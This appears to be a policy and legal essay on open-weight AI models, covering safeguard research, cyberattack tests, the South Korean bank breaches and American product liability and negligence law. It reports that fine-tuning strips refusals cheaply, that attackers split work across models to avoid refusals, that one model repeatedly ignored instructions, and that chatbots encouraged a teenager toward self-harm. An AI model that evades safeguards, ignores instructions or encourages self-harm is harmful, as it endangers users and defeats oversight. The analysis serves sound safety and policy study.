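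Not every large open-weight model is this capable of cyberattacks. In July 2026 the American and British institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench's 41 tasks. It never achieved the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article on the deeplearning.ai website. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 tasks. Although K3 is the larger and more famous model, removing its refusals would have given an intruder much less.

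GLM-5.3 may also be risky when used by someone with no bad intentions. The security research firm Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once and repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). If a company gives such a model access to its files, the model could malfunction and cause harm. Refusals offer little help in that case because they apply to what users request, and a malfunctioning model does something nobody requested.

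### Safeguards meant to last after release

Since people can remove a model's refusals, some researchers try to prevent it from learning dangerous information, most directly by leaving that information out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used a word list to flag suspicious documents and a classifier to judge them, removed the text related to biological threats, and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. To simulate an attack, they then fine-tuned the models on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with safeguards added at the end of training. Filtering did not worsen performance on unrelated tasks.

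That is an impressive result, but the models could still use dangerous information when researchers supplied it. Someone who already has the right documents, or connects the model to a search engine, gets around much of the protection. The method also suits some dangers better than others. A developer can remove rare facts about viruses without much loss, but the ability to attack software is harder to remove because it overlaps heavily with the ability to write and repair software, which is a large part of what customers want. In the malfunction case, removing rare facts wouldn't help, because the chatbot doesn't need them to agree with a teenager that things are hopeless.

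In tamper-resistant training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights so that the simulated attack fails. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) reported safeguards that survived hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Later that year, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2024) showed that fairly small changes to the attack could defeat such defences. The developer has to finish the defence before release, but a real attacker can keep changing the attack for as long as the weights exist. Relying on tamper resistance alone would be unwise until it has survived attackers who are free to choose their own methods.

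Modular training keeps a dangerous subject in one removable part of the model. Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained small models so that text on a chosen subject changed only a reserved group of weights, then deleted that group. In one experiment, which removed biology, an attacker needed seven times as many fine-tuning steps to restore the knowledge as with a common method that suppresses it after training. The approach is less affected by mislabelled documents than filtering is, which matters because nobody can check trillions of words by hand.

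This method could appeal to developers commercially because they could keep the complete model on their own servers for verified biologists and release the version without the deleted part. Z.AI's plan for GLM-5.3's hacking functions would make more sense if it used this method. But the experiments used models much smaller than those people download today, and it is unclear how cleanly a large model would separate one subject from another.

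A developer can also test how dangerous others could make its model before releasing it. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned copies to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) reports that these copies still did worse than o3, OpenAI's hosted model at the time. In biology, they were at most slightly ahead of other open-weight models. OpenAI cites these results as part of its reason for releasing gpt-oss.

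This kind of test protects nobody after the release, but it can stop a developer from publishing a model that it would later want to recall. It is also much fairer to judge a release by what a competent modifier could make of the model than by the original model's refusals. However, the result applies only to the date of the test, because the weights will still be available in two years, when attackers will have better tools and data. OpenAI also chose the two subjects it tested, and neither was how the model treats a vulnerable person over many weeks. A developer could test that too, even if the law never requires it.

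### Recorded harm from downloaded models

The South Korean bank breaches of autumn 2026 are the most prominent harm that people connect with open-weight models. The first came to light on 30 September. A week later, Smalley (2026) reported in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* that the attacks had exposed the data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more institutions. By mid-October, the financial regulator had counted 16 affected firms and about 100,000 exposed personal records, according to Park (2026) in *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*.

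CrowdStrike's investigators found that the attacker used ARTEX, a Chinese-developed tool that looks for ways into a network and tries them on its own (summarised in Lee, 2026, *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*). ARTEX mainly used the language model DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. The attacker also used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 in separate sessions of Claude Code, an Anthropic program that can work with other companies' models.

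The findings Lee reports don't establish whether any of these models ran on the attacker's own hardware. GLM-5.3 needs a data-centre server, so the attacker either had one or used a hosted copy. Grok 4.6 was probably hosted, since Elon Musk's AI company has tended to release weights only for older versions. It is hardest to tell where DeepSeek V4.1-Flash ran, because a compressed copy of its predecessor fits on an expensive laptop, but DeepSeek also offers cheap hosted access to its models. The attacker was already hiding behind other people's internet addresses and may have seen little need to run a model locally.

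The breaches show that a criminal can do serious damage with models whose weights are public, but they don't show that downloading made any difference. Whether the attacker ran the model locally or used a hosted service matters for responsibility, because only a hosting provider could have screened the requests and closed the account, and it may still hold records that would help the police.

Other reports have the same gap. The security firm Deepwatch describes suspected Chinese state-backed intruders who relied mainly on another DeepSeek model. It thinks that dividing the work between models helped them avoid the refusals typical of Western models. This suggests that strict safeguards on one company's model can lead an attacker to use a more permissive one, wherever it runs.

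The South Korean security firm Genians comes closest to documenting misuse of local models. It found several signs that Kimsuky, a North Korean hacking group, had used or experimented with local models among other AI tools. This is good evidence that the group is interested in local models, but it doesn't link a particular harm to one.

The malfunction case also has no well-documented counterpart among local models. The known suits over teenagers and chatbots concern hosted services. Far more people use hosted models, and hosted services keep the records from which reporters and lawyers learn of an injury, so the lack of documented cases doesn't show that local models are safer. A family might never find out that their child had been talking to a model on the home computer.

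When nobody can monitor the model, more depends on the defences of the people it might harm. Park reports that South Korean regulators reviewed 555 financial firms and found security deficiencies at 130. Fixing those would help against an intruder using any model, hosted or local. A small clinic has less money for security than a bank, and a teenager can't reasonably be expected to provide their own.

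## Does American product liability law cover a model that is given away?

A victim can use American product liability law against the developer of a free model only if the model is a product and the release counts as distribution. Some courts have started to treat apps, including one chatbot app, as products. Whether a free release counts as distribution probably depends on why the developer released the model. A victim who meets both conditions must still show a defect, which is much easier if the model malfunctioned than if someone misused it.

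Product liability appeals to victims because some of its rules are strict, meaning that the victim doesn't have to prove negligence, and because they apply to every business in the chain that brought the product to the user.

### Is a model a product?

Judges developed product liability rules for physical goods and mostly kept services and ideas out of them. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, people sued the publisher of an encyclopedia of mushrooms after relying on it and becoming severely ill. The appeals court reasoned that the book's paper and print could be a product, but its ideas could not. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) contrasts this with cases in which courts treated aeronautical charts as products. A language model has something in common with both the encyclopedia and the charts, because its weights are a file that every user receives in the same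 form, but its output is text.

The best-known ruling on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from a federal trial court in Florida. Sewell Setzer, aged 14, spent months talking to characters on the Character.AI app, became deeply attached to one of them, and died by suicide in 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case before trial, so she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true.

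Conway held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She contrasted two earlier rulings, which the lawyer Rinkerman (2026) describes in *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*. One concerned the video game *Mortal Kombat*, which a mother blamed for her son's stabbing, and the other a Lyft app that allegedly distracted a driver.

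*Garcia* never reached a higher court. In July 2025 Conway refused to allow an early appeal, and in January 2026 the parties agreed to settle. She then dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The court filings contain no admission of liability (Fortune, 2026). The ruling in *Garcia* is therefore one trial judge's view of unproved allegations, and other courts need not follow it.

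Rulings on other software and media go both ways:

| Ruling | Subject of the claim | Did the court treat it as a product? |
|---|---|---|
| *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* | Advice in a mushroom guide | No |
| *Wilson v. Midway Games* (2002) | A violent video game | No |
| *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022) | A driver's app | Yes |
| Federal social media litigation in California (2023) | Particular features of the platforms | Yes, for some features |
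| California state social media cases (2023) | The platforms | No, but negligence claims could continue |
| *Ameer v. Lyft* (2025) | A ride-hailing app | Yes |
| *Garcia* (2025) | A chatbot app | Yes, for defects in the app |

The two social media rulings, issued within weeks of each other, show how much depends on the way a judge frames the question. The state judge thought of a product as a static thing and pointed out that each user experiences the platforms differently. The federal judge considered each feature separately and asked whether it was more like a physical object or an idea.

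Some of these disputes have since been settled, which may compensate families but gives later courts no ruling to follow. For example, TikTok and Snap settled a youth addiction case shortly before its trial in January 2026, according to the Associated Press' *TikTok Settles as Social Media Giants Face Landmark Trial Over Youth Addiction* (2026).

AI companies still dispute that product liability law covers chatbots. In a May 2026 motion, Google argued that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are unsuitable for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). OpenAI is asking a federal court to dismiss three suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT isn't a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Pressure on the company is growing, and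 *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued it on one day in October 2026.

Downloaded weights look more like a product than a hosted chatbot does. They don't change unless someone changes them, so the state judge's objection is weaker. Sharkey would ask whether the developer mass-produces the model and exposes many people to the same risk. The Third Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of the law, treats mass-marketed software as a good and custom software as a service. A popular open-weight model would pass either test easily.

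But *Garcia* concerned a complete app, with characters that seemed to type and stammer like people. A developer that only publishes weights doesn't design those features, so a victim would probably have to argue that the weights are a component of someone else's product. Conway allowed a component claim against Google. Under Florida law, the maker of a component is liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into a product and this made the product defective.

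Google had allegedly contributed its own technology and supplied computing services tailored to Character Technologies' needs. Conway added that merely using technology similar to what Google had made public would not make Google a component supplier. That remark doesn't quite fit an open-weight developer, though such a developer would quote it. An app that loads the developer's weights uses the component itself. The victim would still have to show that the weights were defective, because the developer usually plays no part in building the app.

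### Is the output protected speech?

Character Technologies also relied on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. It argued that its users had a right to receive what the chatbot wrote, and that courts had rejected similar claims over songs, films and video games. Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech.

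Her reason was that the company had compared its chatbot to video games and social media without explaining how they were alike. Speech expresses an idea, and the defendants had not shown why words that a language model strings together do. She drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who distinguished an algorithm that carries out a person's decision to exclude a message from one that simply shows users whatever it calculates they will like.

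The free-speech group FIRE calls this analysis "cursory" on its page *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. Conway did leave the main question open, and a company with a better argument might persuade another judge. The issue has come up again in the Florida State litigation, where a widow is arguing that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

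This defence is a bigger obstacle in the malfunction case, because the chatbot harms the teenager only through words. The teenager's lawyers would do better to attack a training choice, such as rewarding the model for agreeing with users, than any particular sentence the chatbot wrote. In the misuse case, the model helps run commands on the clinic's network, and it is hard to see those commands as a message to anyone. The developer could still claim protection for information the model gave the intruder.

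### Does giving a model away count as distribution?

The American Law Institute, a private body, published the Third Restatement's volume on product liability in 1998. It binds a court only if that court adopts it, but judges often follow it anyway.

Section 1 makes anyone "engaged in the business of selling or otherwise distributing products" liable for harm to people or property caused by a defective product they sell or distribute. A neighbour who gives away an old ladder would not be liable under it. The patient's worsening illness in the misuse case is harm to a person, but the clinic's lost income alone would not be enough for liability.

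Under Section 20(b), a business can distribute a product without selling it, including by providing it to promote its use or "some other commercial activity". A free sample is one example, since the company hopes that people who try the product will buy it later.

Ramakrishnan applies these sections to a situation similar to the malfunction case. A developer releases a model's weights without testing it adequately, a teenager downloads a copy, and the model induces the teenager to self-harm. If the developer released the weights to gain a commercial advantage, product liability arguably applies, though Ramakrishnan doesn't consider this entirely clear. If the developer had no such motive, it almost certainly doesn't apply. The teenager could still sue for negligence in either case.

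One commercial motive for giving a model away is to increase demand for something the company sells. DeepSeek, for instance, publishes weights and also sells hosted access to its models. A developer like that would struggle to deny that its free releases promote its paid service. A university that publishes weights so that others can check its research has a much stronger argument that its release is not commercial. Cases in between are harder, such as a start-up with no revenue that hopes a popular release will attract investors. A court might decide such a case on the start-up's emails and investor presentations.

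*Garcia* is of little help on models that are given away, because the user in that case had paid. Character.AI was free to use, but the company also sold a subscription for $9.99 a month, and Setzer bought one.

The reasons for these rules are related to commercial distribution, although it may seem unfair that a teenager's claim should depend on the developer's motive when the injury is the same either way. In a case against Amazon that Ramakrishnan cites, a California appeals court gave three reasons: a business in the distribution chain may be able to make the product safer, it may be the only party the victim can reach, and it can spread the cost of compensation across its customers. A university can also improve a model before release, but it has no paying customers to share the cost of compensation.

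Courts have already extended product liability from sales to leases, and they could also drop the requirement of a commercial motive. Ramakrishnan is wary of that step, partly because it could also make a hobbyist liable for putting a free model into an app. The requirement may matter less than it seems for the strongest open-weight models, because most come from companies. It matters more for altered versions, which individuals can publish for no financial gain.

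The licence is another possible obstacle because it may disclaim liability. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that courts stopped enforcing such disclaimers for physical products decades ago but that software companies still routinely rely on them in their terms of use. A court that called the weights a product might refuse to enforce a disclaimer for them too. In any event, neither the clinic nor its patient agreed to the licence.

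### What makes a model defective?

A product can be defective because of a manufacturing error, an unsafe design or a missing warning. A soft-drink bottle with a hairline crack has a manufacturing defect, because it differs from what the manufacturer intended. Open-weight models rarely have this kind of defect, since every proper download is an exact copy of what the developer released. The teenager would have to challenge the design or the warnings.

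Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) reports that Adam Raine's parents frame their claim against OpenAI this way. The test suits the malfunction case because hardly anyone expects a chatbot to encourage a teenager to self-harm. The developer might reply that it released the weights for programmers, who know that models can behave badly. This defense would be less convincing if the developer had trained and promoted the model as a chatbot.

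The same test works badly for the clinic, because the intruder is the consumer and the model does what he expects. Ramakrishnan cites a 1998 ruling on a fertiliser bomb. The court dismissed a victim's claim against the fertiliser's manufacturer because the victim could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. As Ramakrishnan objects, the injured person's reasonable expectations matter in such a case, not the buyer's. Product liability can protect bystanders, but this test wasn't designed for them.

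Most American courts now judge designs mainly by weighing risks against benefits. Under California's standard jury instructions, for example, the plaintiff must prove that the defendant made, distributed or sold the product and that its design was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The defendant then loses unless it proves that the benefits of the design outweigh the risks. Jurors consider how serious and likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible when the defendant made the product, and what that design's cost and disadvantages would have been.

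The Third Restatement is harder on victims because it requires the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design. Sharkey notes that few courts have adopted this requirement. Under either version, the inquiry is close to negligence, despite product liability's reputation for being strict. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo says that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if the courts consider AI socially useful.

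A product can also be defective if the seller didn't reasonably warn of a risk that wasn't obvious. The victim must show that the missing warning caused the injury. Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the dangers, and Conway allowed that claim to proceed. The teenager's parents could say the same. But a warning on the model's download page might never have reached them, because the teenager used a separate program to download the files. The developer would have needed to get that program's maker to display the warning.

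The duty to warn can continue after a sale. Sharkey argues that AI developers can't just test a model before release and then ignore dangers that appear later. An open-weight developer could publish a notice and ask repositories to display it, but it has no reliable way to reach people who already have the files.

Warnings would prevent almost no harm in the misuse case. The intruder chose the altered model because it was dangerous, and the clinic didn't know it was a target.

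### A safer design for weights that anyone can change

In the malfunction case, the developer could have made the model safer by training it not to agree that things were hopeless and to encourage the teenager to seek help. The user would have had no reason to remove this training. It might make the model less useful to a novelist writing about suicide, but a jury can weigh that loss against a child's safety. Showing that the training would have kept working over weeks of conversation is harder than describing it, because such safeguards can weaken as a conversation gets longer.

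The clinic's lawyers would have much more trouble finding an alternative. Better refusals would not have been enough, because the modifier could have trained those away too. Some safeguards are meant to last after a release, but data filtering works better against biological misuse than against hacking, and researchers have already defeated some forms of tamper-resistant training.

The clinic could suggest that the developer should have kept the model on its own servers. That would have preserved the developer's control, but it would change how the model is supplied rather than how its weights are designed. Users would also lose the privacy and independence that lead people to choose local models.

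When no safer design exists, courts will generally call a product defective only if it is very dangerous and has little social value. A strong coding model has a lot of social value. Ramakrishnan concludes that a design claim will be difficult when a developer gives a useful model to someone it should not have trusted and no effective safeguard was possible. The complaint in such a case is really about the decision to provide the model.

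Sharkey offers the clinic a better argument, based on the Supreme Court case *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries*. A manufacturer supplied turbines without asbestos, and another company later added parts that contained it. As Sharkey describes the ruling, the manufacturer could be liable for failing to warn about the asbestos because it had reason to expect that such parts would be added. Sharkey suggests that the developer of an image generator might similarly have to warn people or build safeguards once the developer learns that users are fine-tuning the model on child sexual abuse material.

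An open-weight developer can expect people to remove a model's refusals. A warning could have helped the workers who handled the turbines, but it would not deter an intruder who wants the altered model's dangerous abilities. The clinic would therefore have to rely on Sharkey's suggested duty to build safeguards, and it would again need to identify a safeguard that the modifier could not remove.

### Judging the model or the developer's work

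Sharkey sees product liability's focus on the finished product as a strength, because outsiders can examine what an AI company released even though they often can't see how the company works. The threat of lawsuits also gives the company a reason to look for dangers and make safer models. Sharkey would combine these lawsuits with government safety checks before release, as the United States does for medicines.

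Ramakrishnan objects that this focus can direct jurors to the wrong question. Because training sets the weights, a harmful tendency may not correspond to any design decision. The developer's mistake may have been testing too little to find the tendency. Asking jurors to imagine an "alternative design" is then an indirect way to ask how much testing was reasonable.

Adding a negligence claim may not solve this. Courts in many states allow both claims, but jurors hear the same evidence for each. A California appeals court has also held that a carmaker could not be negligent in designing a car whose design was not defective. Sharkey, whom Ramakrishnan quotes, responds that a product liability claim can also draw on the developer's choices about cleaning data and testing. Ramakrishnan accepts this but still expects the jury instructions to distort how jurors weigh those choices.

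Both have a point, though Ramakrishnan's objection is weaker for local models than for hosted ones. Several of the article's best examples involve a company that fails to monitor its customers, or a monitoring system that is separate from the model. An open-weight developer does no such monitoring once the model is downloaded. In the malfunction case, jurors can compare the released chatbot with a safer version and learn much about whether the developer did enough.

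In the misuse case, they could study the weights for weeks and still not know whether a careful developer would have published them.

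## Can a developer be negligent for releasing weights that others misuse?

A developer can be negligent for publishing weights that a criminal later uses, even if it gave the model away. To win, a victim must show that a careful developer would have tested the model for longer, held it back or offered it only as a hosted service. Showing that misuse was likely isn't enough, because a useful model may be worth releasing even when some misuse is certain.

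No American court appears to have ruled on whether a developer was negligent in releasing model weights. The first major injury suits over general-purpose models concern hosted chatbots, so lawyers would have to argue by analogy from cases about anthrax, rental cars, donated food and guns.

### A duty to strangers

Negligence depends on how the defendant behaved, so unlike product liability, it doesn't require a sale or other commercial distribution. Under the Third Restatement's volume on physical harm, people ordinarily owe a duty of reasonable care when their conduct creates a risk of physical harm. Ramakrishnan applies this duty to releases with no commercial motive and to conduct that enables a criminal to hurt someone. A university that publishes weights for other researchers could therefore be negligent, even though it probably escapes product liability.

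Courts are much more reluctant to make people protect strangers from dangers that someone else created than from dangers they created themselves. A developer that learns about a rival's dangerous model generally has no duty to warn the people it might harm. Publishing its own model is different because doing so creates a new risk. The developer can't avoid a duty of care by describing its fault as a mere failure to add safeguards, just as a driver who fails to brake can't claim to have done nothing.

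Judges sometimes refuse, for policy reasons, to recognise a duty even when the harm was foreseeable. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), which Ramakrishnan cites, the California Supreme Court held that employers had no duty to stop workers from bringing COVID-19 home to their families. The court accepted that such infections were foreseeable but feared the consequences of letting every infected relative sue. The Restatement lists retail sales of cars and guns among the activities for which a judge should consider policy before a jury hears the case. Courts have ruled that car dealers need not check whether customers have driving licences.

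A developer would argue that publishing a general-purpose model is as ordinary as selling a car. But no-duty rulings cover whole categories of cases, so one holding that developers never owe a duty to the victims of misuse would protect the developer of a model that can break into hospitals along with the developer of one that drafts emails. Ramakrishnan finds that courts often decline to make an exception to the duty of care when a criminal steals something dangerous from the defendant and the harm was both severe and highly foreseeable. A judge who wanted to protect useful releases could instead recognise the duty and dismiss weak claims for lack of breach.

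The other main exception is that tort law generally doesn't make developers pay for purely economic losses from bad code, as Musser explains in *Software Torts and Software Contracts* (2025). In the misuse case, the patient could still sue over the physical injury, but the clinic would probably have to bear its lost income. The South Korean bank breaches caused no known physical injuries, so most of their victims would face the same obstacle in an American court.

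*Tainted Source Code* (Choi, 2025) cites research by Sharkey showing that some courts have allowed claims for financial loss after data breaches. Those claims are typically against a company that held the victim's data. Such a company has a much closer relationship with the victim than a model's developer has with a clinic whose intruder used the model.

### How much care is enough?

Under *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a person is negligent for omitting a precaution if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Judge Learned Hand set out this formula in a federal appeals case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour in 1944, while its attendant was away, and sank. Few precautions remove a risk completely, so in practice the comparison is between the burden of a precaution and the expected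 harm it prevents.

Suppose a developer has just finished a model that is good at finding software flaws. The figures here are invented. If the developer publishes the weights now, there is a 10% chance that someone will use them for a serious attack that would not otherwise have happened, causing $500 million in harm. The developer could instead test the model for three months, let the makers of hospital software fix the flaws it finds, and then publish. Or it could keep the weights and offer only hosted access.

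| Choice | Chance of a serious attack | Expected harm | Cost of extra care | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 10% | $50 million | $0 | $50 million |
| Test for three months, then publish | 6% | $30 million | $6 million | $36 million |
| Hosted access only | 2% | $10 million | $60 million | $70 million |

The cost of extra care includes both the developer's own losses and what the public loses, such as research that needs the weights. On these figures, publishing now is negligent, because testing first would cost $6 million and prevent $20 million of expected harm. Hosted access would prevent another $20 million of expected harm but cost another $54 million. A careful developer could therefore test the model and then publish it.

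If an attack would instead cause $2 billion in harm, hosted access would prevent $80 million more expected harm than testing and publishing, at the same extra cost of $54 million, so it would be the careful choice. With these probabilities, that is true whenever the potential harm exceeds $1.35 billion.

The result also depends on whose losses count. Suppose that only $15 million of the $60 million falls on the developer, and the rest falls on researchers, small companies and people who want privacy. If jurors counted only the developer's loss, hosted access would seem to cost just $9 million more than testing and publishing, and publishing would look negligent even at the original $500 million. Ramakrishnan considers it a major advantage of negligence law that courts can consider benefits to other people, but a developer defending a lawsuit has a strong incentive to exaggerate those benefits.

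No real developer has numbers this precise, and jurors don't normally do the arithmetic. Under California's standard instruction, they decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted. They would probably pay more attention to evidence of what the developer knew, such as a test in which the model broke into a simulated hospital, or an engineer's request for another month of testing.

The timing of a release also matters, because the formula should count only the harm that the release adds. The first developer to publish a model with a dangerous ability adds more risk than the fifth. Ramakrishnan expects releases of models with strong hacking abilities to become easier to justify as such models spread, since defenders can use them to find and fix flaws. In 2024 the American cybersecurity agency CISA described a consensus among security experts that publishing security tools does more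 good than harm. Ramakrishnan cites this view but considers it an open question whether AI models will help defenders more than attackers.

In the malfunction case, the argument about breach would mostly concern testing. Adam Raine's parents, whose case involves a hosted model, allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o into one week to launch it a day before Google's Gemini. Rushed testing is harder to excuse in an open release because the developer can't correct the model afterwards.

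Finding evidence like that takes time and money, so Ramakrishnan proposes that when a model clearly malfunctions, for example by encouraging a user to commit suicide, courts should let the jury infer carelessness from the behaviour alone. This would help the teenager a great deal, but it would not cover every conversation that ends badly. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a user truthfully says they are a lawyer researching AI liability, and the model gives them information that they later use to take their own life. The model's answer may have been reasonable given what the user had told it.

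### When a crime ends the developer's responsibility

A careless developer can still argue that the intruder's crime was a superseding cause. Under section 448 of the Second Restatement, published in 1965, a deliberate crime normally ends the responsibility of someone whose carelessness merely gave the criminal an opportunity, unless that person should have realised that such a crime was likely. Under section 449, the crime is no defence if the likelihood of such a crime was one of the hazards that made the defendant's conduct careless.

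These rules produce different results in two versions of the misuse case. In the first, the developer was careless only because it never tested how its chatbot treats vulnerable people. An intruder then uses the model to break into the clinic in a way that no reasonable tester would have expected. The break-in has nothing to do with the reason the release was careless, so the developer should not be liable for it. In the second, tests showed the developer that the model could break into hospital networks, and the developer published the weights without taking reasonable precautions. The break-in is the harm the developer should have guarded against.

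Once jurors find that the risk of hacking made the release careless, section 449 leaves the developer little room to blame the hacker. The developer has to show instead that it owed no duty or that the release was reasonable.

A lawsuit over a 2001 anthrax death is a useful comparison. Robert Stevens, who worked for a publishing company in Florida, died after inhaling anthrax that someone had mailed to its offices. His widow, Maureen Stevens, sued the federal government and Battelle, a private research institute. She alleged that the anthrax came from them and that they had failed to secure it, even though samples had been missing from an army laboratory since 1992. The defendants replied that they had no duty to protect a stranger from a criminal they could not control.

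Justice Anstead rejected that argument for the Florida Supreme Court in *United States v. Stevens* (2008). Under Florida law, anyone whose conduct creates a "foreseeable zone of risk" ordinarily has a duty to act carefully, and the duty grows with the risk. The court adopted the trial judge's reasoning, which drew on an earlier case where criminals had accosted a British tourist in a car whose number plate identified it as a rental. An appeals court let the claim against the rental company proceed because the company allegedly should have known that criminals in parts of Miami were targeting such cars.

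A developer that publishes a model with strong hacking abilities arguably has at least as much warning as the rental company did. But *Stevens* decided only the question of duty, and it assumed the allegations were true. Anstead noted that a defendant can owe a duty and still not be liable because the victim can't prove causation. Nearly three years later, the United States (2011) was still disputing causation in a motion to dismiss. The government settled for $2.5 million later that year, so no court decided whether it was liable.

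The clinic could point out that the laboratories wanted to keep their anthrax away from the public, while an open-weight developer deliberately gives its model to everyone. The developer could reply that the public had no legitimate use for anthrax, so locking it up took nothing useful away from anyone, whereas withholding weights can. The Florida court also emphasised the "virtually unparalleled risk" of the material, so another court could easily limit the decision to substances like anthrax. It could also decline to follow the decision at all, since it binds only courts applying Florida law.

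### Is the removal of safeguards foreseeable?

In the misuse case, the modifier trained away the model's refusals before the intruder downloaded it. The developer could argue that this alteration, rather than the break-in, was the superseding cause. That argument might have been good when few people knew how to remove refusals, but the method has been widely known for years. In 2023 researchers removed the refusals from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200, and altered copies of GLM-5.3 appeared within days of its release in 2026.

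A developer that publishes a strong model today should expect the same thing to happen. Courts generally ask whether harm of the same kind was foreseeable, so the developer does not have to foresee who will alter the model. Nor does it have to foresee which clinic an intruder will choose, since a break-in at a clinic is the same kind of harm as a break-in at a bank.

A developer that expects someone to remove a model's refusals within a week can't rely heavily on them, so reasonable care should include considering whether the model would be safe enough to publish without them. OpenAI came close to this approach when it tested copies of gpt-oss that it had deliberately made dangerous. A developer that skipped such tests would struggle to claim that it didn't expect the danger.

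But foreseeable misuse does not always make a release unreasonable. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to hack into a crypto wallet and steal the money. Any developer could predict that a few users of such a model would steal. It would still be absurd to hold the developer liable merely for releasing a model that teaches well.

The AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng has argued that liability should apply only to specific applications, not to the underlying models. Ramakrishnan considers a complete exemption for misuse indefensible, though it is unclear how much liability courts should impose instead. The comparison with a programming teacher is a strong reason to limit liability, but it does little to excuse a developer whose own tests showed that its model could be used to attack hospitals.

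### Does it matter that the model was a gift?

*Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (Choi, 2026) finds that free releases of AI models reflect a common assumption that nobody can sue over software its author gave away. The paper traces this assumption to charitable immunity, an old rule that protected charities from lawsuits and that most American states abandoned or cut back during the twentieth century. In those states, a charity hospital that carelessly injures a patient generally can't defend itself by pointing out that the treatment was free.

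Choi's 2025 article develops the argument for ordinary software by comparing it with donated food and blood. At common law, the fact that contaminated food was a gift did not affect the donor's liability. Legislatures later gave donors partial immunity. For example, the federal Bill Emerson Good Samaritan Food Donation Act of 1996 protects people who donate food in good faith unless they intend harm or are grossly negligent, meaning extremely careless.

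Choi proposes a similar compromise for donated code. Donors would be liable if they were grossly negligent or fell below the standard of a competent professional, but not for every ordinary mistake. Academics who publish code purely as research would be exempt to protect free speech. Choi extends these principles to open-weight models.

The food analogy fits the malfunction case well, because a chatbot that encourages self-harm is defective and the teenager had no way to detect the defect in advance. It fits the misuse case less well, because the model did what the intruder wanted. A closer comparison would be giving a good kitchen knife to a stranger who then stabs someone. Choi is right that the model's price should not decide the case, but the clinic would still have to prove that publishing the model was careless.

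Choi's view is unusual even among people who favour software liability. Choi cites a review of legal scholarship that found no article supporting liability for open-source developers. One reason is the enormous public benefit of free software. An audit of 1,067 software codebases found open-source code in 96% of them. Nobel and colleagues note that open models also bring start-ups and researchers into the field and allow independent oversight, although large companies can use openness to strengthen their own position. Developers who give their work away receive little of this benefit as income, so they may have no money to pay damages.

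Volunteers would find it especially hard to defend a lawsuit. Choi describes how attackers spent about three years trying to take over XZ Utils, a compression program on hundreds of millions of computers. They pressed its only maintainer, an unpaid hobbyist named Lasse Collin, until they gained control. In 2024 they inserted a backdoor, which another volunteer found before it spread widely. Suing Collin would have done little to make software safer and might have led other volunteers to quit.

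Even a defendant who wins may have to pay a lot for lawyers, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability* argues about libel by AI models. A company like OpenAI can afford the best lawyers, but a new competitor may not be able to. The post acknowledges that American courts have generally allowed claims over unsafe designs in other industries despite these costs.

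Concern for volunteers is a good reason to hold unpaid individuals to a gentler standard, such as Choi's gross negligence test. It is a much weaker reason to protect the developers of the strongest open-weight models, because Z.AI, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and OpenAI are companies that can hire lawyers and pay for testing. A university laboratory falls in between, but the Hand formula already lets a court consider the value of its research and the burden of further precautions.

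### The comparison with gun makers

Gun makers also know that some people will use their products for crimes, and American law has treated them leniently. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), relatives of people killed with handguns argued that manufacturers had marketed and distributed their guns negligently. New York's highest court found that the manufacturers owed them no duty of care. It was concerned about the huge number of possible claims and the long chain between manufacturer and shooter, and it saw too little evidence that the manufacturers could have prevented the killings.

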